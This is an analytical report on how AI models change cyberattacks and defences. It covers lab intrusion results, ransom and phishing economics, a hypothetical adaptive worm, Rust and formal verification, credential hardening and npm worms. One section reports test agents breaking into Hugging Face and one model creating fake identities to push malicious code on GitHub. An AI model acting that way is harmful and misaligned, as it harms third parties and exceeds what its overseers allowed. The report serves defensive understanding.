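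These simulated networks had no defenders or security software, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the attacker. Irregular did test whether models could avoid detection. Astra succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts and Sol in 51, so the new model was no better at avoiding detection, although it was much better at breaking in. This supports the case for automatically isolating infected computers, though the result comes from a small part of a set of 22 tasks.

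Hutchins makes a different objection, that AI attacks are expensive. In his MalwareTech article he calculated that each attempt, at 100 million tokens of Mythos Preview, cost between $2,500 and $12,500. Since three attempts in ten succeeded, a complete takeover cost about $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

Those figures were already out of date when Hutchins published them, because a newer version of Mythos Preview had doubled the success rate. Prices have also fallen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of what Hutchins assumed. If the new model succeeded only as often as the newer Mythos Preview, each takeover would cost roughly $1,300 to $6,700.

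Even the old price was low compared with a ransom. If a gang demands $1 million and 31 per cent of victims pay, the share in Verizon's latest data, a takeover is worth $310,000 on average. At $4,000 an attempt, the gang would profit if one attempt in 77 succeeded. For now, human intruders may be cheaper or better. But a gang can add AI-run attempts much faster than it can recruit skilled people, which could let it attack many more companies at once.

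### Tailoring deception

Herley's argument that most people are safe from targeted attack depends on a person having to spend time on each target. Suppose a scammer spends $10 worth of a person's time researching each target, fools one target in 20 and earns $20 from each victim. The scam earns an average of $1 per target, so it loses $9 on each. A model that used 50,000 tokens on the same research would cost between 40 cents and $2 at Anthropic's November prices, and at the lower figure the scam would make a profit.

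This still wouldn't be a scalable attack in Herley's sense, but the cost per target is now too small to matter. A cheaper model would make more of these scams profitable, and a scam takes much less skill than a browser exploit.

The field evidence is thin. Healey repeats a claim that AI-written phishing messages now outperform those of professional human testers, but gives no numbers. Verizon found that phone and text lures in phishing exercises got about 40 per cent more clicks than email. That may make automated calls attractive to attackers, though the finding isn't about AI. Passkeys would still stop fake sign-in pages from working, however convincing the lure.

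### Could a worm adapt to each machine?

Conficker's makers had to write each of its methods in advance. A worm that carried or contacted a language model could instead examine each machine it reached and choose a method that suited that machine. Patching one flaw would then leave the worm with others to exploit.

An adaptive worm would also be slow. Hutchins points out that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". But a slow worm can still spread if enough of its attempts succeed. Suppose each infected machine makes one serious attempt an hour to infect another, and owners take a day on average to clean it. Each infection then gets about 24 attempts, so the worm spreads if more than one attempt in 24 succeeds. If one in ten succeeds, the number of infected machines doubles about every 12 hours and, starting from one machine, passes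 18,000 within a week. If safer defaults cut the success rate to one in 100, the worm dies out.

Running the model also costs money. At $10 an attempt and ten attempts per infection, each victim costs $100, far more than the few cents a criminal gets by selling access to an infected computer. A worm that depended on a commercial model would stop when the provider closed the account. Attackers could instead run an open-weight model, but the best ones need more powerful chips than most victims' computers have. An AI-driven worm is therefore more plausible as a weapon, or as a way of spreading ransomware inside large companies, than as a mass worm like Blaster.

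### Attacks that AI agents have already carried out

The best-documented AI attacks on real systems happened by accident, during safety tests. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the barriers around it.

AISI had a similar incident in July. It disclosed that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations while it was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of the models, Mythos 5, created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, where programmers share software. AISI called this a supply-chain attack, meaning an attempt to reach victims through software they trust. Mass attackers value this method because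 one success can reach everyone who installs the software.

Neither incident involved a criminal trying to make money, so they show what agents can do outside a simulation, not how often anyone uses them. Healey cites one criminal case, which researchers described as the first ransomware infection in which an AI ran the whole extortion. Such reports can be misleading. Hutchins recalls that security companies announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

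### Has AI already changed how break-ins start?

In Verizon's 2026 report, 31 per cent of data breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, while the share that began with stolen or guessed credentials fell from 22 to 13 per cent (Infosecurity Magazine, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Part of the shift comes from a change in Verizon's method. The fall in credential abuse explains little of the rise in exploits, because it would have lifted the exploit share only to about 22 per cent if the number of other breaches had stayed the same.

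Verizon suggested that attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the rise, because the breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025, before what Help Net Security calls the "explosion" in AI-assisted flaw-finding and months before the jump in exploit writing that Anthropic measured. Organisations also had 50 per cent more critical flaws to patch than the year before and took longer to patch them, which could explain much of the rise even if attackers used no AI.

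Verizon also reported that the median attacker had researched or used AI help for 15 documented techniques, and a few had done so for 40 or 50. This shows AI being applied to known methods, but not how many attackers use it or whether it made them more successful.

Healey, writing in July 2026, expects AI to bring back the conditions of 2003, when there were so many exploitable flaws that attackers hardly needed to deceive anyone. The exception, he thinks, will be long espionage operations against careful defenders, where attackers will still depend on deception. He cites an estimate that the worms of 1999 to 2004 cost more than $250 billion in today's money. He thinks the surge in flaws will end once defenders have found and fixed most of them, but he expects rich organisations and customers of the big technology platforms to be protected first, and hospital equipment, factory controls and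 home routers last.

In September, Hutchins saw very little criminal use of AI. He expected attackers' breakout times to keep falling, as they had since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. CrowdStrike reported an 89 per cent rise in attacks by groups that use AI, but he thought the company never showed that AI had made intruders faster. The usual routes through a company network are so alike that an ordinary script could follow most of them. He believes criminals haven't written one because they already succeed often enough by hand. When they want automation, they rent a service that somebody else has built.

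Healey and Hutchins disagree less than it seems, because Healey is predicting and Hutchins is mostly describing the present. The autumn models strengthen Healey's premise that flaws and exploits will become plentiful. The iPhone kits Coruna and DarkSword show that criminals will use exploits on a large scale when they can get them, although those exploits seem to have come from the surveillance trade rather than AI. But most of the break-ins that Microsoft's specialists reported to customers in 2025 still began with ClickFix or phishing, and people were still involved in 62 per cent of the breaches Verizon studied, which counts against Healey's prediction.

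Laboratory scores weaken Hutchins's argument about cost, but they can't refute his account of what criminals do, which rests on more than a decade of studying their operations from the inside. His point about rented services may turn out to support Healey's view. If one group builds a reliable AI attack service on an open-weight model, other criminals would only have to pay to use it, as Blackhole's renters did.

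## Can safer code remove the flaws that AI finds?

AI models find so many flaws partly because most of the important software is written in languages that make dangerous mistakes easy. Programmers can switch to languages that prevent many of those mistakes. Google has been doing this with Android since about 2019, and its figures are the best evidence of how much the switch helps.

### What a memory-safety flaw is

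A program stores its data at numbered positions in the computer's memory. The older languages C and C++ let a program read or write at the wrong position, and an attacker who can trigger such a mistake may be able to take over the program.

FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers, had a flaw of this kind in its file-sharing code for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues explain that the code copied part of each incoming message into a 96-byte space, but checked only that the part was no longer than 400 bytes. A long message could overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory, including the record of which instruction to run next. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of the machine.

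Another common mistake takes four steps:

1. The program reserves some memory for a message.
2. It stores a reference to that memory.
3. It releases the memory, and other data moves in.
4. It uses the old reference, and reads or changes the wrong data.

A C compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, will usually accept the code in step 4. The Rust compiler rejects it, because in Rust every piece of data has one owner and no reference may outlast the data it points to. For a mistake like the one in FreeBSD, Rust checks the size of each space while the program is running and stops the program if a copy doesn't fit. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but can't take it over this way.

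Some code has to handle memory directly, for example to control hardware. Rust allows this in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of the safety checks that the compiler normally does.

### Android's record

The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the year. The last row of the table is derived from the other two.

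| | 2019 | 2024 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | 36 |
| Share of all Android flaws | 76 per cent | 24 per cent |
| All other flaws | About 70 | About 114 |

The other flaws are a rough comparison group. If researchers had lost interest in Android, both kinds should have fallen, but only memory-safety flaws did. In 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of all the flaws for the first time. Google was also improving its old C and C++ code over these years, so the new languages may not explain the whole decline.

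These are counts of flaws, not of attacks, and the change protects only the code it applies to. In March 2026 Google patched 129 flaws. Attackers were exploiting one of them, a memory error in a display component from the chipmaker Qualcomm (BeyondMachines, 2026).

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw, before release, in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in Google's C and C++ code. The ratio is 5,000 to one, which Vander Stoep cautiously gives as "more than 1000x".

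Although the estimate rests on a single flaw, chance alone can't change it much. Finding one flaw is statistically compatible with an expected number as high as 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, and the ratio would still be about 900. A bigger weakness is that the estimate counts only the flaws people have found. Most of Android's Rust is only a few years old, while researchers have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer. Android may also use Rust for different jobs than C and C++.

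About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or about 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines had flaws at the same rate as C code, they would contain about 200. Even if they contain a few dozen flaws that Google has missed, unsafe Rust is much safer than C.

Rust did not slow Google's programmers down either. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spent 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size.

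### Why new code comes first

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Flaws fell anyway because they are concentrated in new code. People find and fix flaws as code ages, and Google models the decline as exponential:

density at age t = density when new × e^(−t/λ)

Five-year-old code had 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code if the average lifetime of a flaw (λ) is about 4.1 years, the figure from a 2022 study of open-source software. It had 7.4 times fewer if λ is about 2.5 years, the figure from Android and the Chromium browser.

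Suppose a company has added the same amount of C code every year for ten years. The newest tenth of the code then contains between 24 and 34 per cent of the flaws. If the company writes all new code in Rust from then on, the flaws in its C code fall by 71 to 86 per cent in five years, even if it rewrites none of that code. Google concluded that it did not need to replace all its old code.

AI weakens that conclusion. Researchers can measure the lifetime of a flaw only after someone has found it, so the figures leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. Mythos Preview found many that were ten or twenty years old. The oldest, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had been there for 27 years and let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings, which works out to a few hundred dollars each.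 MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (November 2026) reported a similar discovery in the start-up software of most servers.

The effect on the worked example can be large. If one flaw in ten is so obscure that people never find it, and the rest last 2.5 years on average, the total falls by 63 per cent instead of 86 after five years without new C code. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining flaws are ones that only AI would find.

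It still makes sense to make new code safer first, since otherwise programmers keep adding flaws while others remove them. But defenders can no longer assume that old code that handles data from strangers is safe just because it has survived. They have to rewrite it, contain it or check it.

### Four ways to protect code

| Approach | What it makes impossible | What can still get through | Barrier or friction? |
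|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in a memory-safe language | Memory errors in ordinary code | Mistakes in unsafe blocks, the compiler or the standard library | Hard barrier |
| Hardware memory tagging | Some memory errors | Errors where the tags happen to match | Partly each |
| Sandboxing | Direct access from a hijacked program to the rest of the computer | A flaw in the sandbox | Hard barrier until someone finds a flaw in it |
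| Machine-checked proof | Any behaviour that breaks the specification | Anything the specification leaves out | Hard barrier |

AI has made it easier to rewrite code in safer languages. Google's security team used it to translate giflib, a C library that reads GIF images, into Rust. The team then tested the translation with differential fuzzing, which feeds the same generated inputs to the old and new versions and compares the results. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version runs as fast as the old one, but AI translations still need human oversight. Giflib is small, so its translation is little evidence of how well AI could translate a whole operating system. But small libraries that read untrusted files are a good place to start, and Chromium has already switched to Rust for reading PNG images, web fonts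 and a common data format.

Rust also has flaws. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers using an AI scanner found several memory errors in Rust's standard library, some of which could occur even in a program with no unsafe blocks of its own. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude found a compiler bug, more than seven years old, that let a five-line program read memory it had already released. Such bugs are of limited use to attackers, because most programs will never contain the unusual code that triggers them, and an attacker can usually choose only the data a program receives, not its source code. Fixing the library or the compiler also protects every program rebuilt afterwards.

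**Memory tagging** protects old C code without a rewrite, but needs a chip that supports it. In the version from Arm, whose chip designs are in most phones, the chip gives each small block of memory one of 16 tags and stores the same tag in references to that block. If the two don't match, the chip can stop the program. When tags are random, a wrong reference still matches about one time in 16. An attack on a million phones would then succeed on about 62,500 of them, or 240 if it needed three separate matches. The failures would crash programs on the other phones, which could alert the maker. If the system always gives neighbouring blocks different tags, an overflow from one block into the next fails every time. Google's Pixel 8 supported tagging in 2023 but left it off by default. Apple turned on its own version by default in the iPhone 17 in 2025.

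**Sandboxes** have done less well against AI. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox inside Chrome's JavaScript engine. Separately, it combined four flaws in one browser to get past both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. But when it started with an ordinary user's account, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. It also found a memory error in the unsafe part of an otherwise memory-safe program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

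FreeBSD's defences, by contrast, did not apply to the flaw described above. The compiler setting that guards against overflows covered only certain types of data, and this code used another type. A stronger version of the setting existed, but FreeBSD had not turned it on. FreeBSD also doesn't randomize where its kernel is loaded in memory.

The defences that held in April may not hold for long. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described how an unreleased model took over Linux remotely, without any user action, and broke into Chrome and Safari after one click. The Linux attack may have used a different part of the system from the one that withstood Mythos Preview. Even so, one model's failure to break a defence is weak evidence that the defence is a hard barrier. Rust's ownership rules are more dependable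 because, like the end of AutoRun, they remove what the attack needs.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification proves that a program behaves well on every input the proof covers, while testing shows this only for the inputs someone tried. To verify a program, people first write a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the chip that runs it. They then write a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker examines every step.

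Writing the proof used to take experts years, so almost nobody did it for ordinary software. AI suits the task because, as Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction*, the checker will reject any invalid proof the model writes. He expected AI to make verification common, and within a year several groups had used it to verify real software.

- **No-crash proofs.** In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, made with the company Theorem. Claude proved that 239 test programs built on these libraries would finish without a crash or memory error for any input under 64 megabytes. Anthropic said that the work took a few weeks.
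- **Signal.** In November Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of them is that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.
- **A whole program on an ordinary PC chip.** Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers everything one Linux program does while it runs. Leip's company believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

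OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 33 lines for each machine instruction in a typical program. That is too much for anyone to read, but reading it all isn't necessary. For Signal, the AI wrote 6.5 million lines of proof, and people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specification and chip model, or one for every 250 lines of proof.

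Those trusted lines are now the weak point. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, argue that the difficulty has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. Anthropic's specification requires only that a program finish without crashing, and such a program can still give the wrong answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover only particular entry points in each library and assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V chip. Most computers and phones use other chips, for which a compiler produces different instructions. The Signal proof is stronger in this respect because it covers code for the kind of chip found in phones.

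Even the failed attempts at proof were useful, because they often pointed to real errors. Claude found hundreds of errors that earlier automated testing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

### Could AI find and patch everything instead?

The alternative is to keep the old code and use AI to find its flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives software companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to do this. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and publishes a running count.

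VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analysed that count in November.

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported in total | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded only 15 more fixes. These numbers understate what the project has achieved because they leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). For open-source software, though, finding flaws is no longer the slow part.

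Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to check each report. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. That is hard to reconcile with the 94.2 per cent accuracy that Anthropic gives for its findings overall, though curl's reports are a small sample. Accuracy also depends on the kind of flaw. Memory errors are easy to confirm because testing tools can detect them automatically, and all 112 that an earlier Claude model reported to Firefox were real.

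*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before sending them to maintainers, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. This spares the maintainers, but somebody still has to do the checking. AI can also write patches, and maintainers could accept a patch sooner if a machine-checked proof showed that it removed the flaw.

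Patching removes flaws that attackers would otherwise find. Google and Anthropic independently discovered the same 18-year-old server flaw, so criminals with a similar model might well have found it too. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models.

But each patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. A patch helps people who install it quickly but can put everyone else in more danger. Rewriting a library before anyone finds its flaws reveals less to attackers about where those flaws are, though people who keep the old version remain exposed.

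Few of the flaws that AI has found so far have been used in attacks. VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks on only two of them. Perhaps the patches arrived in time, or perhaps criminals would never have used most of these flaws anyway. If the second explanation is right, defenders could fix thousands of flaws and prevent very few break-ins.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to fix them. Galois sells verification, but its argument is sound for small pieces of code that many other programs depend on. Most other software has no specification to prove it against and won't get one soon, so its users will keep relying on patches.

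### What safer code leaves open

A logic error is a mistake in the rules a program follows rather than in how it handles memory. If a website lets people in without a password when they visit its pages in the wrong order, an exact translation of its code into Rust will do the same. Memory tagging won't stop this because no memory error occurs, and a sandbox won't because the program is using access it is meant to have. A proof can rule out the error, but only if the specification includes the rule that the error breaks.

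AI is also getting better at finding these errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 old errors. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the model found 11 by reading the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the program should obey. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 without being told the rule. A written specification therefore helps defenders find errors even if nobody attempts a proof, though it would help an attacker's model too.

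Misconfiguration is a mistake by the people who run the software. An administrator may open an office's file sharing to the internet, as some of WannaCry's victims had done, or leave a customer database readable by anyone. The software is working as configured. Its maker can choose safer defaults, but can't always tell a mistaken setting from one that meets an unusual need.

An attacker who logs in with stolen credentials does not need a software flaw. Attackers first got in by exploiting flaws in fewer than a third of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, so even perfect code would not have prevented the initial break-in in most of them. It might still have stopped some of those intruders later, when they tried to take over more machines.

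## Can credentials and networks be built so that one break-in does not spread?

An employee who opens the wrong file may give an attacker control of one office computer. A gang that wants a large ransom has to reach the servers and hundreds of other machines. To reach them, it needs a credential that works on them, a network connection to them, and usually an account with more access than its owner's job requires. Companies and software makers can remove these without knowing how the attacker got in, so the protection still works when the first break-in used a flaw they didn't know about.

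### From one computer to the whole company

When someone logs in to a Windows computer remotely, Windows may keep a hash, or scrambled form, of the password in memory until that person logs off. Many systems accept the hash itself as proof of identity, so a thief doesn't need to unscramble it. In his MalwareTech article, Hutchins describes a common mistake in which an IT department uses a powerful account to log in to an employee's computer and fix a problem. If an attacker already controls that computer, they can copy the hash and use it across much of the network. Many companies also give every computer the same local administrator password, so a hash from one machine works on the rest.

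Suppose that an attacker can connect from each captured computer to m others, and that the secrets stored on it open a share s of them. Each captured computer then leads to

R = m·s

more. With 200 reachable machines and secrets that open 5 per cent of them, R is 10 and the attacker soon has most of the network. If the company blocks connections between workstations, so that only four servers are reachable, R falls to 0.2 and the attacker ends up with 1.25 computers on average. A different administrator password on every machine could have the same effect by lowering s to 0.1 per cent.

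The formula treats all computers alike, but some hold much more valuable secrets than others. If one workstation in 50 holds the login of an administrator who controls the whole network, an attacker who has broken into one workstation has a 2 per cent chance of finding that login, and an attacker who has broken into 50 has a 64 per cent chance.

| Measure | What it takes from the attacker | On by default? | What it can break |
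|---|---|---|---|
| Credential Guard | Stored Windows secrets that malware can copy | In some business editions of Windows | Saved remote-desktop logins and some automatic network logins |
| Windows LAPS | One administrator password for every machine | No | Support routines that rely on the shared password |
| Segmentation | Connections between workstations | No | Direct file sharing between employees' computers |
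| Least privilege | Powerful accounts on ordinary machines | No | The convenience of one account that can do everything |

Credential Guard keeps the secrets in a small protected system that runs beside Windows, where malware can't read them even with administrator rights. According to Windows OS Hub, a site for administrators, it switches on automatically in Windows 11 Enterprise and Education from version 22H2, if the hardware supports it. Microsoft's *Credential Guard overview* lists the same default for computers running Windows Server 2025 that belong to a company network, except domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins.

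Credential Guard has side effects. Microsoft's *Considerations and known issues when using Credential Guard* warns that logins saved in the Remote Desktop program stop working. Credential Guard also doesn't protect website passwords, because the browser needs the password itself. Univention's *Windows 11 Credential Guard Effects on FreeRADIUS Network Authentication* describes how the new default can break automatic login to an office network. Univention advises against turning Credential Guard off, but an administrator facing complaints may do it anyway. Microsoft has made that choice slightly less risky. According to its *Manage NTLMv1 changes and prevent network authentication issues in Windows* (2025), updates from 13 October 2026 make recent versions of Windows block credentials based on one very old login method where Credential Guard is off.

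Hutchins argues for all four measures from long experience, but gives no figures for how many intrusions they stop. Microsoft should be able to get better evidence for Credential Guard by comparing editions of Windows 11 that got the new default with those that didn't, as it compared versions of Windows after the AutoRun update. But companies that buy the Enterprise edition probably also have more security staff, so it would be most useful to compare the same companies before and after they upgraded.

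The other three measures depend on each company's administrators. Hutchins calls the shared administrator password a major risk that companies often overlook. He also thinks most office computers rarely need to connect directly to one another, so blocking those connections should cause little disruption. But Microsoft can't know which connections a particular company needs, or which permissions each employee needs, so it can't choose one setting that suits everyone. Conficker and WannaCry both spread through connections that administrators had opened on purpose. According to Hutchins, executives often see this kind of work as slow, expensive and disruptive, and buy monitoring instead.

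None of these measures requires defenders to be faster than the attacker, so shorter breakout times matter less. Hutchins also notes that AISI made its simulated company network deliberately vulnerable. The AI models' successes there are weak evidence of how they would do on a network with all four measures. Adopting the measures only partly may protect a network less than it used to, though, because it costs little to have an AI model keep looking for the one forgotten account with too much access.

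### Stolen cookies that stop working

The login tokens that infostealers copy from browsers are reusable secrets too, and a passkey can't protect them. Browsers keep these tokens in small files called cookies. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that software alone can't reliably prevent the copying on any operating system. Google's design therefore lets the thief take the cookie but makes it expire quickly:

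1. When the user signs in, Chrome has the computer's security chip create a pair of keys. The private key can't leave the chip.
2. The site keeps the public key and gives the browser a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie is about to expire, the browser proves to the site that it still has the private key.
4. The site issues a new short-lived cookie.

If a cookie lasted ten minutes, a thief who copied it at a random moment could use it for five minutes on average. An ordinary cookie may work for weeks, which gives the thief time to sell it. While malware is running on the victim's computer, it can still misuse the account from there, but that is harder to do in bulk than copying cookies from hundreds of thousands of machines and searching them later for valuable accounts.

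Google released the feature for Chrome on Windows in early 2026. Ackerman and colleagues say it arrived in Chrome 146, while Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, says Chrome 145. On 28 May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the feature was on by default for Google accounts, with no setting to turn it off. Other websites have to add support themselves, and the feature doesn't yet work on computers without a suitable chip.

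Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no number. Even a large reduction wouldn't show that fewer people lost accounts overall, because thieves can still use cookies from sites that haven't adopted the design.

### Worms in software packages

An attacker who steals the secrets on a programmer's computer can use them to spread an attack far beyond one company. Most programs today include packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people wrote. JavaScript programmers get theirs from npm, a public registry that GitHub runs. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites a finding that anyone who installs the average package implicitly trusts 79 packages from other people. If each of those had a one in 1,000 chance of being hijacked in a given year, the chance that at least one was hijacked would be 7.6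 per cent.

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. Attackers took over the accounts of maintainers, the people who look after packages, and added a script to those packages that ran when anyone installed them. The script searched the computer for secrets, including tokens, which are codes that let a program publish to npm without a person logging in. The worm then used stolen tokens to infect more packages.

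GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. Both steps were detection. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) then proposed to change how publishing works:

- **Short-lived tokens.** Publishing tokens would expire after seven days, and older types would disappear.
- **Trusted publishing.** The service that builds a package proves its identity to the registry and gets a temporary credential for that one job, so the project has no permanent token for a thief to find. PyPI, the registry for the Python language, introduced this in April 2023 and npm in July 2025.
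- **Stronger login.** Maintainers who publish by hand would need a second factor, with passkeys or security keys gradually replacing codes from an app.

A seven-day limit on token lifetimes makes a stockpile of old tokens useless, but it does little against a fast worm. A token stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, and one later worm infected hundreds of packages in under four hours.

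In May 2026 GitHub went further by introducing staged publishing, which holds a new version of a package until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. According to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026), a project can require its build service to publish only this way. On 8 July GitHub also released npm 12, a new version of the package installer that no longer runs a package's install scripts unless the user has allowed them.

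The change to install scripts closely resembles the end of AutoRun. Gooding (2026) reports in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* that almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 had run at install time. Only 2.2 per cent of packages declare such scripts, so most should install as before. Some widely used tools need them, including ones that process images or control a browser. If nobody approves the script, the program may fail later, when it tries to use the missing part. The new default doesn't stop malicious code elsewhere in a package, which runs when the programmer's software uses the package.

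### Did the later attacks shrink?

| Date | Attack | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud | More than 500 packages removed |
| November 2025 | Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads |
| May 2026 | Attack on the @antv packages | 639 malicious versions in an hour |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | More than 430 packages with two billion monthly installs |
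| September 2026 | Return of the May worm | Four packages |

The November figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The ChainDrop figures come from Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026).

The attacks had not shrunk by August. ChainDrop hit fewer packages than Shai-Hulud 2.0, but people normally downloaded those packages about 23 times as often. Normal downloads don't show how many computers installed a malicious version, and nobody has a reliable count. The number of malicious versions is also uncertain. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 2,212 on the first day, while CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported over 1,300 two days later.

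ChainDrop began on 4 August, less than four weeks after npm 12 was released, so many programmers must still have had an older version. It is therefore a poor test of the install-script default, but a better one of the publishing reforms, some of which had been available for a year. The attack exposed several gaps in those reforms.

The attackers first took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library. They added malicious files to the project and started a new release, which the project's own build service published with a valid signed record of its origin. With trusted publishing, there is no token to steal, but that doesn't help when the attacker controls the project that the registry trusts. Palo Alto Networks found that ChainDrop could also copy temporary credentials from the memory of build machines, and that it used stolen npm tokens to infect more packages.

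Those tokens are the same kind of fallback that lets credential stuffing continue. GitHub does not expect to stop tokens that skip the second factor from publishing directly until around January 2027. An attack on axios, a very widely used package, showed the same weakness in March 2026. Its maintainers had already used trusted publishing, but the attacker published two malicious versions from the lead maintainer's hijacked account.

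InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) notes that the strongest protections, trusted and staged publishing, are still optional and unevenly adopted. Staged publishing would probably have stopped the first malicious release of keyv, unless the attackers could also pass the maintainer's second factor. It still relies on a person noticing a problem before approving a release.

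Trusted publishing has had flaws of its own. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described another malicious package with a valid record of origin. In October, GitHub fixed a weakness that had left more than 1,500 packages open to hijacking. An attacker could claim the abandoned name of a project that npm still trusted, according to *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026). GitHub now cancels links between packages and projects if nobody validates them within 48 hours.

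The September return involved only four packages, but that is weak evidence that the reforms had begun to work, because this attacker may not have been able to reach any others. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the four packages carried the same malicious file as the attack in May. They got past npm's new scanner, which checks every package before anyone can install it, even though security companies had published the file's fingerprint months earlier.

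The best independent figures come from Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026). Of 4,229 malicious versions of existing npm packages released since April 2023, 119 were published through the project's own trusted publisher. That is under 3 per cent, so most attackers have not needed to take over a build service. This low share doesn't show that trusted publishing is hard to defeat, because npm did not offer it for much of that time.

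Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, ten on npm and two on PyPI. Half of the 41 malicious releases were offline within about three hours. Waiting a day to install new releases would have avoided 36 of them, and waiting a week would have avoided 40. Since July, GitHub's Dependabot, which automatically proposes updates to projects, has by default waited three days before proposing a new release, except for security fixes.

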